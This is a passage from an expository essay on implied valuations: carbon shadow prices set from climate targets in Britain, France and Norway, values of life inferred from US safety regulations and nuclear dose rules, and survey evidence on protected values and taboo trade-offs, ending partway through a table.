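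Whichever totals are right, they don't determine the price at the limit, which depends on marginal costs. A target's total benefits can exceed its total costs even if the target is too strict, because avoiding the first degree of warming may be worth far more than it costs while avoiding the last tenth is worth less. Total benefits can also fall short of total costs even if a slightly stricter target would be better than a slightly looser one, for example where a tipping point lies just beyond the limit.

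In Tol's figures, moving from 2°C to 1.5°C costs an extra 1.8 percent of output and brings an extra benefit of 0.4 percent. This is closer to a marginal comparison, and it counts against the stricter target far more clearly than the totals do. It is also less sensitive to the baseline, the warming assumed without any policy. Tol's main baseline reaches 4.8°C by 2100, which he considers too hot. With a baseline of 3.9°C, the total benefit of the 2°C target falls from 2.8 to 1.8 percent of output, but the benefit of going on to 1.5°C hardly changes, because the damage avoided in that last half degree doesn't depend on how hot the baseline is.

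The total cost of meeting a climate target also doesn't determine the carbon price. Tol cites IPCC estimates that the 1.5°C target would cost between 0.5 and 6 percent of output in 2030, a 12-fold range. The carbon price for the same target and year runs from $30 to $1,100, a 37-fold difference.

### Official prices in Britain, France and Norway

Governments that have adopted a target often need a carbon price for ordinary decisions, such as whether to build a bypass. In 2009 Britain switched from basing this price on estimates of damage to basing it on the cost of meeting its targets. *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions*, a 2021 paper by BEIS, then the business and energy department, kept this method but revised the figures, mainly because the targets had changed. The Regulatory Policy Committee gives the current values as £273 a tonne for 2025 and £398 for 2050, in 2022 prices. Analysts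 are to test their results with values 50 percent higher and lower, so the range for 2025 is about £137 to £410.

The British path rises by only about 1.5 percent a year, which would be too slow for a single budget at any usual discount rate. But British law sets separate limits on emissions for successive five-year periods. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *Q&A*, describes draft legislation for 2038 to 2042, under which emissions would fall to 87 percent below their 1990 level by 2040. To the extent that the country cannot move emissions from one period to another, each period has its own shadow price, and Hotelling's rule does not connect these prices.

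A series of French commissions, chaired since 2008 by Alain Quinet, has set the value of a tonne of emissions, according to the Toulouse School of Economics interview page *Alain Quinet*. The price the commissions recommend for 2030 has risen each time, from €100 in 2008 to €250 in 2019 and €300 in 2025 (not adjusted for inflation).

France Stratégie's *La valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2019), the report of the second commission to the government's planning agency, gives several reasons for the first increase. The target had become stricter, since France now aimed for net zero emissions by 2050. Expectations about technology had also changed, and emissions had not fallen as fast as they should have. A government that delays cutting emissions has to make the remaining cuts faster, which raises its official price per tonne. If that price is read as a valuation, the government appears to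 care more about the climate because it neglected its target.

The French record also allows a rough version of the cost-change test. An official with a fixed valuation of the harm would have loosened the target when costs rose, but France tightened it. France may have raised its valuation, since evidence of damage was accumulating in the same years, or it may never have set the target by comparing costs with damage.

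The third commission, in which Gollier took part, explicitly followed Hotelling's rule. Its price path starts at €256 in 2025, up from €187 in the previous path, and grows by the official discount rate of 3.2 percent a year (France Stratégie, 2025). It reaches €563 in 2050 and €771 in 2060, then stays constant. The higher starting price accompanies a stricter target for 2030, a 50 percent cut in emissions from their 1990 level instead of 40 percent. OFCE (2025), a French economic research institute, explains that a price growing at the discount rate minimizes the total cost of the transition. Gollier gave nearly the same figures at the Getlink event, about €250 now and €600 in 2050.

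These values are different from carbon taxes. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) describes the French value as a benchmark for planning and warns against treating it as a desirable level of taxation, because governments can also reach the target with standards and subsidies.

The Norwegian review shows how much such a number depends on judgment. Wangsness and Rosendahl removed the scenarios with a large overshoot, then those that relied on implausible amounts of bioenergy with carbon capture. That left 20 of the original 84, with 2050 prices between €125 and €14,236 a tonne. They thought the median of €806 was probably too low for Europe, partly because models that could not meet the 1.5°C limit produce no price. One of their two options therefore uses the 55th percentile, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They recommend this option in their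 summary.

| Source | 2025 | 2050 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, official values (2022 prices) | £273 | £398 | 1.5% |
| France, third Quinet commission (2023 prices) | €256 | €563 | 3.2% |
| Wangsness and Rosendahl, upper option (2016 prices) | €166 | €1,014 | 7.5% |

All three start from roughly the same target, net zero emissions around mid-century. The Norwegian path has the lowest price in 2025 and the highest in 2050 because it follows the steep growth that Gollier found in the models. This difference is unlikely to mean that Norwegians care less than the French about a tonne emitted today and far more about one emitted in 2050.

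Wangsness and Rosendahl also explain when to use a price of this kind. If a project raises emissions and nobody has to offset the increase, the world suffers the damage, so the analyst should use the social cost of carbon. If a trading scheme with a fixed cap covers the project, other firms emit less, and the relevant cost is the permit price. If a binding national target covers it, the relevant cost is the target's shadow price.

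### Stern, Stiglitz and their critics

The United States instead based its official carbon price on damage. That price originated in a lawsuit by an environmental group over fuel economy standards that left out the cost of future climate change. The group argued that officials had implicitly valued this damage at zero. A federal court ruled for the group, and the government began to estimate a social cost of carbon in 2008.

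Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, want to replace this estimate, or at least check it against a price computed from the target. They argue that the models behind it leave out extreme risks and the fact that the poor suffer most, and assume that warming cannot slow economic growth. They also object to the discount rates. At 3 percent, preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth only $5.20 today, and at 7 percent it is worth 10 cents. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon range from below zero to more than $2,000 a tonne.

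The cost of meeting a target over the next decade or so seems easier to estimate, because it mostly involves known technologies. A commission that Stern and Stiglitz led in 2017 put the price needed for the Paris targets at $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030. Noah Kaufman and colleagues (2020) used a more recent target, net-zero American emissions by 2050, and computed only the near-term prices, which came to $77 to $124 a tonne in 2030. The American government's interim social cost of carbon, published in 2021, was $62 a tonne for 2030.

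Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) replied in the journal *Science* that a price based on a target is no estimate of the benefits of cutting emissions, whatever its advocates call it. They made four objections:

- The price rests on a political decision. The first Trump administration had no climate target, so its price would have been zero.
- It depends on guesses about future technology and policy. British analysts, for instance, got a lower price by assuming that the country would buy emission cuts abroad after 2030.
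- American law requires agencies to compare the costs of major rules with their benefits, and this price contains no benefits.
- It looks only at one country's own target, whereas the social cost of carbon counts damage everywhere and so encourages countries to act for one another.

The first objection matters most for implied valuations. When a carbon price is computed from a target, the decision about how much a tonne of carbon matters is made in choosing the target, where no analyst has to defend it. A reader who sees "£273 per tonne" in a cost-benefit study may well mistake it for an estimate of the harm that the tonne does.

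But politics can affect damage estimates too. The Trump administration lowered the American figure for 2030 to $8 by counting only damage within the United States. Aldy and colleagues answer that this change was never widely accepted because it departed from standard economics, and that regular scientific review would make it harder to repeat. They are right that evidence can correct errors in a damage estimate. Evidence can also correct the cost estimates behind a target-based price, but it can't show that the target is right unless someone also looks at the damage.

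Each side says the other's method is too uncertain. Aldy and colleagues cite prices from $135 to $5,500 a tonne for the 1.5°C target, and note that target-based prices in the IPCC database vary more than the US government's estimates of damage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the government's estimates came from only three models with many assumptions in common. Kaufman and colleagues' range is narrow for a similar reason, since they looked only at the near term and fixed the date for reaching net-zero emissions. Neither method seems clearly more precise once all its assumptions can vary.

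Stern and colleagues answer the legal objection with what amounts to the whole argument for implied valuations. They suggest that a price based on the target can stand in for the social cost of carbon, because whoever chose the target "would have explicitly or implicitly compared benefits and costs". On their account, the international community knew what the models recommended and chose 1.5°C to 2°C because more warming carried unacceptable risks that it could avoid at an acceptable cost.

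This reasonably describes what many governments thought, but an acceptable total cost does not show what cutting the last tonne was worth. Stern and colleagues themselves write that a correct social cost of carbon should match the marginal cost of cutting emissions at the level of warming where the costs of action and the remaining damage are about equal. Nobody has shown that the Paris targets are at that level, and the bargaining that produced them gives little reason to expect it.

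As a fallback, they propose that American agencies keep the damage models and add a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations. This resembles the second set of REMIND runs, where part of the price came from damage and part from the limit. It would at least show readers how much of a carbon price comes from each. The price would still depend on how officials wrote the limit, and a concentration limit that allowed overshoot would be a poor choice by Coppens and Venmans's ranking.

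Much of the dispute depends on whether the target actually limits emissions. In Britain, where the limits are law, an extra tonne from a new road should lead to a cut somewhere else, and £273 is an estimate of what that cut costs. The American target for 2050 was a presidential pledge. If the country was going to miss it, or the next president was going to drop it, no cut elsewhere would have offset an extra tonne from an American road, and the cost to the world would have been the damage that tonne did.

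## Regulation in force: values of life inferred from safety rules

The shadow prices of climate targets come from models of the future, but those of safety rules can be estimated from past decisions. Regulators have banned some products and allowed others, often after estimating each ban's cost and the number of deaths it would prevent. An analyst can infer from these decisions the value of life that would justify them. If regulators were applying a single unstated value, the inferred values should be roughly the same for every rule.

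### Working backward from a decision

An early version of the method comes from development planning. In 1972 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization published guidelines by Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen for judging public projects in poor countries. Evaluators needed to know, for instance, how much more weight a government gave to income for the poor than to income for the rich, but ministers rarely gave a number. The guidelines suggested showing ministers several versions of a project and inferring the number from their choice. Suppose one irrigation scheme yields $100 million, of which poor farmers get $20 million, and another yields $90 million, of which they get $40 million. A minister who picks the second values a dollar for a poor farmer at least as much as $1.50 for anyone else.

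The economist Daniel McFadden developed a statistical method for such inferences in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975). In a sequel with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways' choices of freeway routes and tested whether politics influenced them as well as costs and benefits. He sought a rule that the agency behaved *as if* it were following, whether or not officials had it in mind.

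For safety rules, the analyst gives each possible rule a score:

aM − bC + u

Here M is the number of deaths the rule would prevent, C is its cost, and u stands for everything the analyst can't observe, such as lobbying. The regulator adopts the rule if the score is positive. The analyst finds the weights a and b that make the actual decisions most likely, and a/b is the implied value of preventing a death. The method needs data on both adopted and rejected rules.

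### Speed limits

In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), studied 21 states that did so. Drivers there went only about 2.5 miles per hour faster, but Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that the fatality rate rose by roughly 35 percent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage of about $12 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third.

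This figure is an upper bound, because a state that accepted one more death in return for time savings worth $1.54 million can't have valued preventing that death at more than $1.54 million. To estimate the value itself, Ashenfelter and Greenstone modelled why some states were more likely than others to raise the limit. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

Even the bound depends on what legislators expected, because the calculation uses the deaths that followed, which nobody could have known in 1987. A legislature that expected a 10 percent rise in deaths would have thought it was gaining time worth about $5.4 million per death. The bound also falls by half if an hour in a car is worth only half the hourly wage.

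### Asbestos and pesticides

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided which of 39 asbestos products to ban. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper 1996) uses the agency's own estimates of costs and cancer cases for 31 of them, 21 of which the agency banned. The weights that best fit these decisions are 4.85 per cancer case avoided and 0.099 per million dollars of cost, so the implied value of avoiding a case is about $49 million in 1989 dollars. Predicting a ban whenever the cost per case avoided is below that value matches 27 of the 31 decisions.

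The ban can look cheap or absurdly expensive, depending on which products are counted. By the agency's estimates, banning all 21 products would cost $530 million and prevent about 201 cancers, an average of $2.6 million each. Drum brake linings for the repair market account for 136 of those cancers, at $100,000 each. Automatic transmission parts are at the other extreme, at $500 million per cancer, although banning them would cost only $200,000 in total. The White House budget office often ranked rules by their average cost per life saved, and Van Houtven and Cropper note that it could have made the ban look bad by singling out the transmission parts. They prefer the cutoff, which shows roughly where the agency stopped. In the magazine Resources, they explained that they called the cutoff the "value of a life" only "for lack of a better term".

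The $49 million figure probably understates what the agency accepted. The EPA counted the cancers as if the ban would prevent them immediately, though most would have appeared decades later. Discounting them over ten years at 3 percent a year, the rate the agency applied to costs, would raise the figure to $65 million. The agency also assumed that substitutes for asbestos would be harmless. A federal court overturned the ban in 1991, partly for these reasons and partly because it thought the EPA had given too little weight to costs, so the $49 million may reflect what the agency was willing to impose but not what the courts were willing to enforce.

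Cropper and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, earlier examined the EPA's decisions on pesticides suspected of causing cancer. Between 1975 and 1989 the agency considered 19 of them in 245 uses on particular food crops, and banned 96 of those uses. The decisions implied a value of $35 million, in 1986 dollars, for each cancer avoided among the workers who apply pesticides. The agency was less likely to ban a use if growers' organizations had commented on it, and more likely if environmental groups had. Van Houtven and Cropper used a simpler model of the same decisions and got $51.5 million in 1989 dollars, with a standard error of $30 million. For people who eat the treated food, the implied value was below $100,000.

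Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether the EPA was applying a hard limit. In this alternative model, the agency bans any pesticide that exposes some group to more than an acceptable risk, whatever the ban costs, and weighs costs against benefits only below that level. The best-fitting limit for pesticide applicators was a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100. Van Houtven and Cropper concluded that this model explained the decisions no better than weighing alone. But the data hardly favour either account, because the test statistic was 7.80 and 7.82 would have been enough to reject pure weighing at the usual 5 percent level.

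### Laws that forbid weighing costs

The statutes behind the asbestos and pesticide decisions are unusual because they let the EPA balance costs against benefits. Van Houtven and Cropper point out that all but two relatively minor American environmental laws ruled this out. The Clean Water Act let the agency consider the costs of wastewater standards but not the benefits. The Clean Air Act's provisions on general outdoor air quality let it consider only health.

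The Supreme Court confirmed this reading of the Clean Air Act in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Industry groups had challenged new standards for ozone and fine particles, arguing that the EPA should have considered cost. The Court ruled unanimously that it may not. The law calls for standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, and that clause does not mention cost. States can still consider costs when deciding how to meet the standards.

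An economist can compute a shadow price for the ozone standard, but that price isn't a valuation, because the law forbids weighing costs against benefits when setting the standard. Congress chose this procedure in 1970 without knowing what limits would result or what they would cost.

Officials might weigh costs anyway. In the *Whitman* case, a lower court had objected that ozone and fine particles seem to do some harm at any level above zero, so the EPA needed a principle for choosing one level over another. The Supreme Court answered that "requisite" means sufficient but no stricter than necessary. That leaves much room for judgment, and an official who privately thought a stricter standard ruinously expensive could call it unnecessary.

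The 1970 Clean Air Act told the EPA to limit toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic with "an ample margin of safety" and without regard to cost. Yet the ten decisions that Van Houtven and Cropper list under this provision from before 1987 are consistent with a hidden price. On the agency's estimates, someone who valued avoiding a cancer at any fixed sum between about $14 million and $70 million would have made all ten.

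One of these decisions, from 1982, also shows why marginal costs matter. The agency had two ways of reducing leaks from existing benzene plants:

| Option | Cancers avoided a year | Cost a year | Average cost per cancer | Cost per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.310 | $0.68 million | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Stricter, rejected | 0.324 | $6.32 million | $19.5 million | about $400 million |

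The EPA refused to pay $400 million to prevent a cancer, though an analyst who looked only at the averages would put the figure at $19.5 million. The decision by itself shows only that the agency's valuation, if it had one, was between $2.2 million and $400 million.

A rule that ignores cost when deciding whether to regulate fits the ten decisions almost as well. Under this rule, the EPA would impose the cheapest available control wherever the most exposed neighbour faced a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 2,000, and otherwise do nothing. The rule matches nine of the ten decisions. The exception is a group of phosphorus plants on which the EPA imposed no control, although the risk was 1 in 1,000. Ten decisions are too few to be confident that the agency was weighing costs, though the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, thought it was and sued.

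In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had improperly considered costs, which the agency could do only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Van Houtven and Cropper found that the EPA's behaviour changed after the ruling. The implied value of preventing a cancer case stayed at about $15 million where the most exposed person's risk was below 1 in 10,000, but jumped to $217 million where that risk was higher.

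The $217 million results from applying the method to a regulator with threshold priority, and it would be a mistake to read it as a valuation. The model keeps the weight on cancer cases constant at 21.67, while the weight on each million dollars falls from 1.47 to about 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dividing the first weight by the second therefore gives a very large number. If the agency had obeyed the court perfectly, the weight on costs would have been exactly zero and the implied value infinite.

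### Do the prices agree?

The figures so far differ by a factor of more than 500:

| Decision | Value per death or cancer avoided | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Higher speed limits | $1.54 million | Upper bound |
| Asbestos, whole ban | $2.6 million | Average cost |
| Asbestos, cutoff | $49 million | Estimated threshold |
| Pesticides, workers who apply them | $51.5 million | Estimated threshold |
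| Pesticides, people who eat the food | under $0.1 million | Estimated threshold |
| Toxic air pollutants before 1987 | about $15 million | Estimated threshold |

The speed-limit figure is in 1997 dollars and the others are in 1989 dollars, but inflation explains very little of the spread.

The largest survey is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), in which Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to emission controls. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost billions of dollars per year of life saved. The median cost per life-year was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

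A wide spread in cost per life saved can be consistent with a single hidden price. Adopting a rule shows only that the regulator's price is at least as high as the rule's cost per life saved, so a regulator with a price of $100 million a life would adopt rules that cost $100,000 a life as well as rules that cost $100 million. Showing an inconsistency requires finding an expensive measure that a regulator accepted and one with a lower cost per life saved that it refused.

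In 1990 the EPA required controls on benzene waste that cost about $179 million per cancer avoided. The year before, it had declined to tighten limits on radioactive emissions from Department of Energy sites, which would have cost about $7 million per cancer avoided. No single price explains both decisions. The same is true of the two groups exposed to pesticides, since the same officials decided on both in the same reviews.

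#### Waste

Many economists conclude that regulators are saving lives inefficiently. Tengs and Graham calculated in 1996 that Americans were spending $21.4 billion a year on 185 life-saving measures and preventing about 56,700 deaths. The same money, spent where it did the most good, could have prevented another 60,200.

The calculation assumes that money saved by dropping one rule could be spent on saving lives another way. If the EPA dropped an expensive rule on benzene, chemical companies would keep the savings, and no hospital would get a larger budget. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling also pointed out that many of the expensive environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect.

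#### Errors in the estimates

Heinzerling had made a similar objection to an even better-known set of numbers. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist in the White House budget office, published a table of 44 regulations and their costs per life saved. The costs ranged from about $100,000 to $72 billion, with the highest for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. Politicians, judges and academics copied the table for years as proof that regulation was out of control. The table also includes the $132 million figure for the cattle-feed hormone, which Gillette and Hopkins quoted.

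In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Heinzerling made three main criticisms of the table:

- Agencies had never issued some of the most expensive rules, and had rejected several of them outright.
- Morrall often replaced the agencies' estimates of risk with much lower ones of his own.
- He discounted future deaths at 10 percent a year. A cancer that appears 30 years after exposure then counts for about a seventeenth of a death today, which turns a cost of $5 million per life into $87 million.

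The objection about rejected rules is decisive for anyone inferring valuations, because a rejected rule gives an upper bound. An agency that rejects a rule costing $1 billion per life saved has shown that it will not impose that much to save a life. Writers who cited the table as evidence of what agencies were willing to spend drew the opposite conclusion.

Discounting is harder to settle. Economists argue that if future costs are discounted and future deaths are not, any life-saving programme looks better each year it is delayed, so it never starts. That seems a good reason to discount deaths at the same rate as costs, but it doesn't justify a rate of 10 percent. At 3 percent, the same cancer counts as about two fifths of a death today, and most of the effect disappears.

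Morrall replied in 2003 with a new table of 76 regulations that agencies had issued. The cost per life saved still varied by several orders of magnitude and was still far lower for rules against accidents than for rules against cancer. Heinzerling was right that the old table was a poor guide to what regulators had done, but the wide variation in costs did not come from including rules they had rejected.

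Errors may also account for some of the lowest values. The EPA estimated that one fungicide caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts and another 200 through almonds. It assumed that residues stay at the legal maximum until someone eats the nuts, although most of the fungicide is gone by then. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that officials privately discounted such figures. If officials believed the true number of cancers was a hundredth of the estimate, an implied value of $100,000 per estimated cancer would be $10 million per cancer they actually expected.

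#### Differences between risks

The remaining possibility is that regulators had reasons to treat some deaths differently from others. The typical worker who applied pesticides faced a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 from them, compared with 1 in 100 million for someone who ate the food. Reducing a large risk to an identifiable group may well be worth more per death avoided than reducing a tiny risk to everybody. But some of these workers may already have received higher pay for the danger.

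The benzene and radiation decisions look less arbitrary when compared by the risk to the most exposed person. The most exposed neighbour of a benzene waste site had a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 1,000, ten times the highest risk near the Energy Department's facilities. After the 1987 ruling, officials were legally required to consider that risk first. They applied a limit to each person's risk, and the cost per cancer avoided followed from that limit.

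Studies of wages at the time put the value of a statistical life at about $5 million, a tenth of the asbestos cutoff. Van Houtven and Cropper found it hard to believe that the involuntary nature of the risk was worth the other $44 million. Researchers can ask people directly how much extra they value avoiding involuntary risks, but the decisions alone don't show whether regulators deliberately placed a premium on avoiding those risks or made a mistake.

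All three explanations probably hold for some rules. The hypothesis that rules share one hidden price fits reasonably well within a single programme, such as the asbestos ban, where the same officials compared similar products using the same estimates. It fails across programmes, so an analyst who infers a value of life from a rule in one programme has no reason to expect it to match the value implied by a rule in another.

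### A limit and a price together

American nuclear regulation sets a hard limit on each person's radiation dose and, separately, an explicit price for reducing doses further. The annual limit is 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Fortune (2026) equates the public limit to about ten chest X-rays. Below these limits, the rules have required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

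The price helps in judging what is reasonable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) sets it at $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is a unit of total dose, so ten people who each receive 0.1 rem have a combined dose of one person-rem. To get this figure, the Commission multiplies a value of a statistical life of $9.0 million by a risk of 5.8 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem and rounds the result. Analysts also check their conclusions at $2,600 and $7,800, which are 50 percent below and above the standard price.

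The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has raised the price it puts on radiation exposure without changing the 5-rem limit. In 1995 it raised the price from $1,000 to $2,000, and the old figure was also meant to cover property damage around a plant. The later increase from $2,000 to $5,200 was about two thirds after inflation. If the limit had expressed the Commission's valuation of a death, one would expect it to have become stricter, unless protection had also become more expensive.

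According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, the 1991 revision of the standards set the radiation limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. This method compares risks between workers and does not consider the marginal cost of shielding.

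When both the limit and the price apply, the marginal cost of protection splits into two parts. Suppose a power plant can use a robot for a repair at a cost of $8,000 per person-rem avoided. At a price of $5,200 per person-rem, the robot costs more than the harm it avoids, but the plant has to use it if the worker would otherwise exceed the 5 rem limit. Of the $8,000, $5,200 is then the price of the harm and $2,800 is the shadow price of the limit. The carbon price in some climate models split in a similar way, with part coming from damage and part from the budget.

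The $2,800 can't be a valuation of life. Suppose another repair involves a total dose of 12 rem, however many people share it. Two workers would get 6 rem each, which is illegal, while three would get 4 rem each, which is allowed. If the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, the expected number of fatal cancers is about 0.007 either way. Hiring the third worker costs money but doesn't reduce expected deaths, so the cost per death avoided is infinite. The money pays for a fairer distribution of the risk. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists additional workers among the measures whose cost companies could compare with the person-rem they avert, but a worker who only shares the dose averts no person-rem, so this comparison would assign no value to hiring one.

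The July 2026 proposal would keep the dose limits and abolish ALARA. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies could instead cite cost to justify stopping at a given level of protection, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. The Commission argues that people had come to interpret ALARA as "as low as possible". If so, companies were sometimes paying far more than the official price, and an analyst who inferred the Commission's valuation from their spending would have arrived at a figure several times too high. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the proposal, told Fortune that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the Commission should improve the rule.

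In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump had asked the Commission to consider going further and relying on fixed limits. In the purest version, companies would only have to show that doses were below the limit. The Commission rejected that version because there is no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and any such threshold would probably be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of a worker's legal annual limit. It expects its own proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, roughly 1,800 more person-rem a year, or about one additional death from cancer, would cancel out that saving.

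## Surveys and experiments: whether people refuse to trade

Past safety rules show what regulators imposed, but rarely whether a better offer would have changed their minds. Researchers can instead put hypothetical offers to the public. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a loss, such as the felling of a forest, and ask each person the most they would pay to prevent it. People with ordinary preferences name a sum. People who rank the forest above every other good should offer everything beyond what they need to live on, and refuse any payment for allowing it to be felled.

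In practice, many people who object to the trade answer zero, as do people who don't care about the forest. Edwards therefore recommended in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values* that surveys also ask about people's motives. A sum offered out of moral commitment doesn't measure how much better off the forest makes the person offering it.

### The price of a Scottish pine wood

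*Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (Spash and Hanley, 1994) analysed 198 responses from street interviews conducted by a market research company. The interviewers told people that loggers were about to clear Crannoch Wood, a remote Highland pine forest where pine martens and capercaillies live, and that only donations to a charitable trust could save it. People named the most they would give, then said whether animals (or, in other versions, plants or ecosystems) had a right to protection, and whether that right held whatever the cost to society.

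Three quarters of them, 148 people, thought it did. But 102 of the 148 had just named a sum. Spash and Hanley classed the other 46, who had offered nothing and made up 23 percent of the sample, as having lexicographic preferences. In a separate sample of 125 students, 68 wanted protection at any cost, and 15 of them named no sum.

The 23 percent may be too high, because only 31 of the 46 who offered nothing said that the law should protect biodiversity without people having to pay. The other 15 had other reasons, which for some may have been lack of money. The figure may also be too low, because Spash and Hanley suggest that people who named a sum might still vote for a law against any loss, and contribute only because there is no such law. The average offer was about £8, and people who believed in absolute rights offered about as much as the rest.

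An £8 offer to a trust also doesn't show what someone would accept for the loss of the wood. Spash and Hanley didn't have the funds to ask that question, although the answers should show an absolute ranking most clearly. Many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot, since 71 percent were totally unfamiliar with the official definition of biodiversity.

Spash and Hanley also cite a 1991 American survey about eagles, turkeys, coyotes and salmon, in which about a quarter of people gave lexicographic answers. Another 70 percent gave answers that fitted neither lexicographic nor ordinary preferences, so the survey gives economists little basis for putting a price on these animals.

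### Protected values

Psychologists have asked about absolute limits more directly. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the term for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, particularly money. They argue that protected values are rules about actions rather than outcomes. People who hold a protected value about forests tend to think that buying shares in a company that destroys forests is wrong even if the purchase would change nothing, and that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. A protected value is therefore more like one of Nozick's side constraints than a limit on total harm.

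Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold protected values. In the first of seven experiments, 50 students judged 13 actions and could call each one unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They did so 57 percent of the time. The figure was 28 percent for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins and 90 percent for a company dumping its trash in a river.

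The interviewer then asked the students for benefits that would justify each action they had refused. They could think of some for about half of their refusals but withdrew only a tenth. In a later online experiment, some people had to look for exceptions to half of the items. Absolute refusals fell from 48 to 34 percent on those items and hardly changed on the others.

People also had less trouble than one might expect choosing between two protected values. In another experiment, participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights. In two thirds of the cases where both programmes were protected, they saw nothing immoral in cutting either. In 23 percent of these cases they thought such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when neither programme was protected.

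### When the harm is small or unlikely

If no benefit can make up for a harm, it might seem that no benefit can make up for a risk of it either. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as government officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ran from cheaper farming in America to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ran from a stomach ache for one eater in a million to the extinction of several species. An objection counted as absolute if the person would accept the wheat only without any harm, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, people approved the wheat this often:

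| Chance of harm | Cases without an absolute objection | Cases with an absolute objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |

The share of answers that were absolute objections also depended on the benefit. It was 30 percent when the wheat helped American farmers and their customers, and 19 percent when it reduced malnutrition. Even for the stomach ache, the share was 11 percent, though it is hard to believe that anyone puts an infinite value on avoiding a stomach ache.

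Still, objectors withheld their approval in 57 percent of cases even when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. Those who did approve may have treated such a small chance as zero. To check this, the last experiment also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125. Twenty-nine people had absolute objections to some harms but not others. Baron and Leshner found that both the amount and the probability of harm affected what these people would allow, and that neither effect differed significantly in size between the two kinds of harm. With so few people, they could easily have missed a difference.

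Some of these responses are consistent with an absolute ranking. Lazar and Lee-Stronach showed that if the value of money has an upper bound, someone can refuse any sum to accept a disaster that is sure to happen and still accept a small risk of it. Their argument applies to the students who would not fell an old forest for any benefit, but not to people in the last experiment who thought no chance of a harm should be allowed and then accepted a 1-in-10-million chance of a single instance more than half the time.

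Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs with small risks and extrapolating to large ones. Suppose someone approves the wheat when the chance of extinctions is 1 in 10 million but not when it is 1 in 100,000, and the benefit is worth $1 billion. They then value avoiding the extinctions at between $100 trillion and $10 quadrillion. But the calculation is correct only if a harm that is sure to happen is exactly 10 million times as bad as a 1-in-10-million chance of it, and someone with bounded values for money would deny that. The answers also depend on the order of the questions. In the last experiment, people had absolute objections to some harms. They accepted those harms 36 percent of the time if they judged the risks first, and 18 percent of the time if they stated their principles first.

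Later studies found that protected values are less uniform than this research suggests. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* reproduced the indifference to quantity with only one of two methods of eliciting preferences. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental choices and described the outcomes as either gains or losses. The wording strongly affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones, so at least some refusals are quite stable.

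### Outrage at the person who weighs

Putting a price on some things offends people, whatever the price. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, note that people are offended when asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested whether people are also offended by someone who merely considers such a trade.

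In their experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In some versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or spend it on equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a *taboo* trade-off, because it sets a sacred good against money. In other versions, he had one liver and two equally sick boys, which is a *tragic* trade-off between two sacred goods. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The readers' average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

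| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over $1 million for the hospital | 1.5 | 3.4 |
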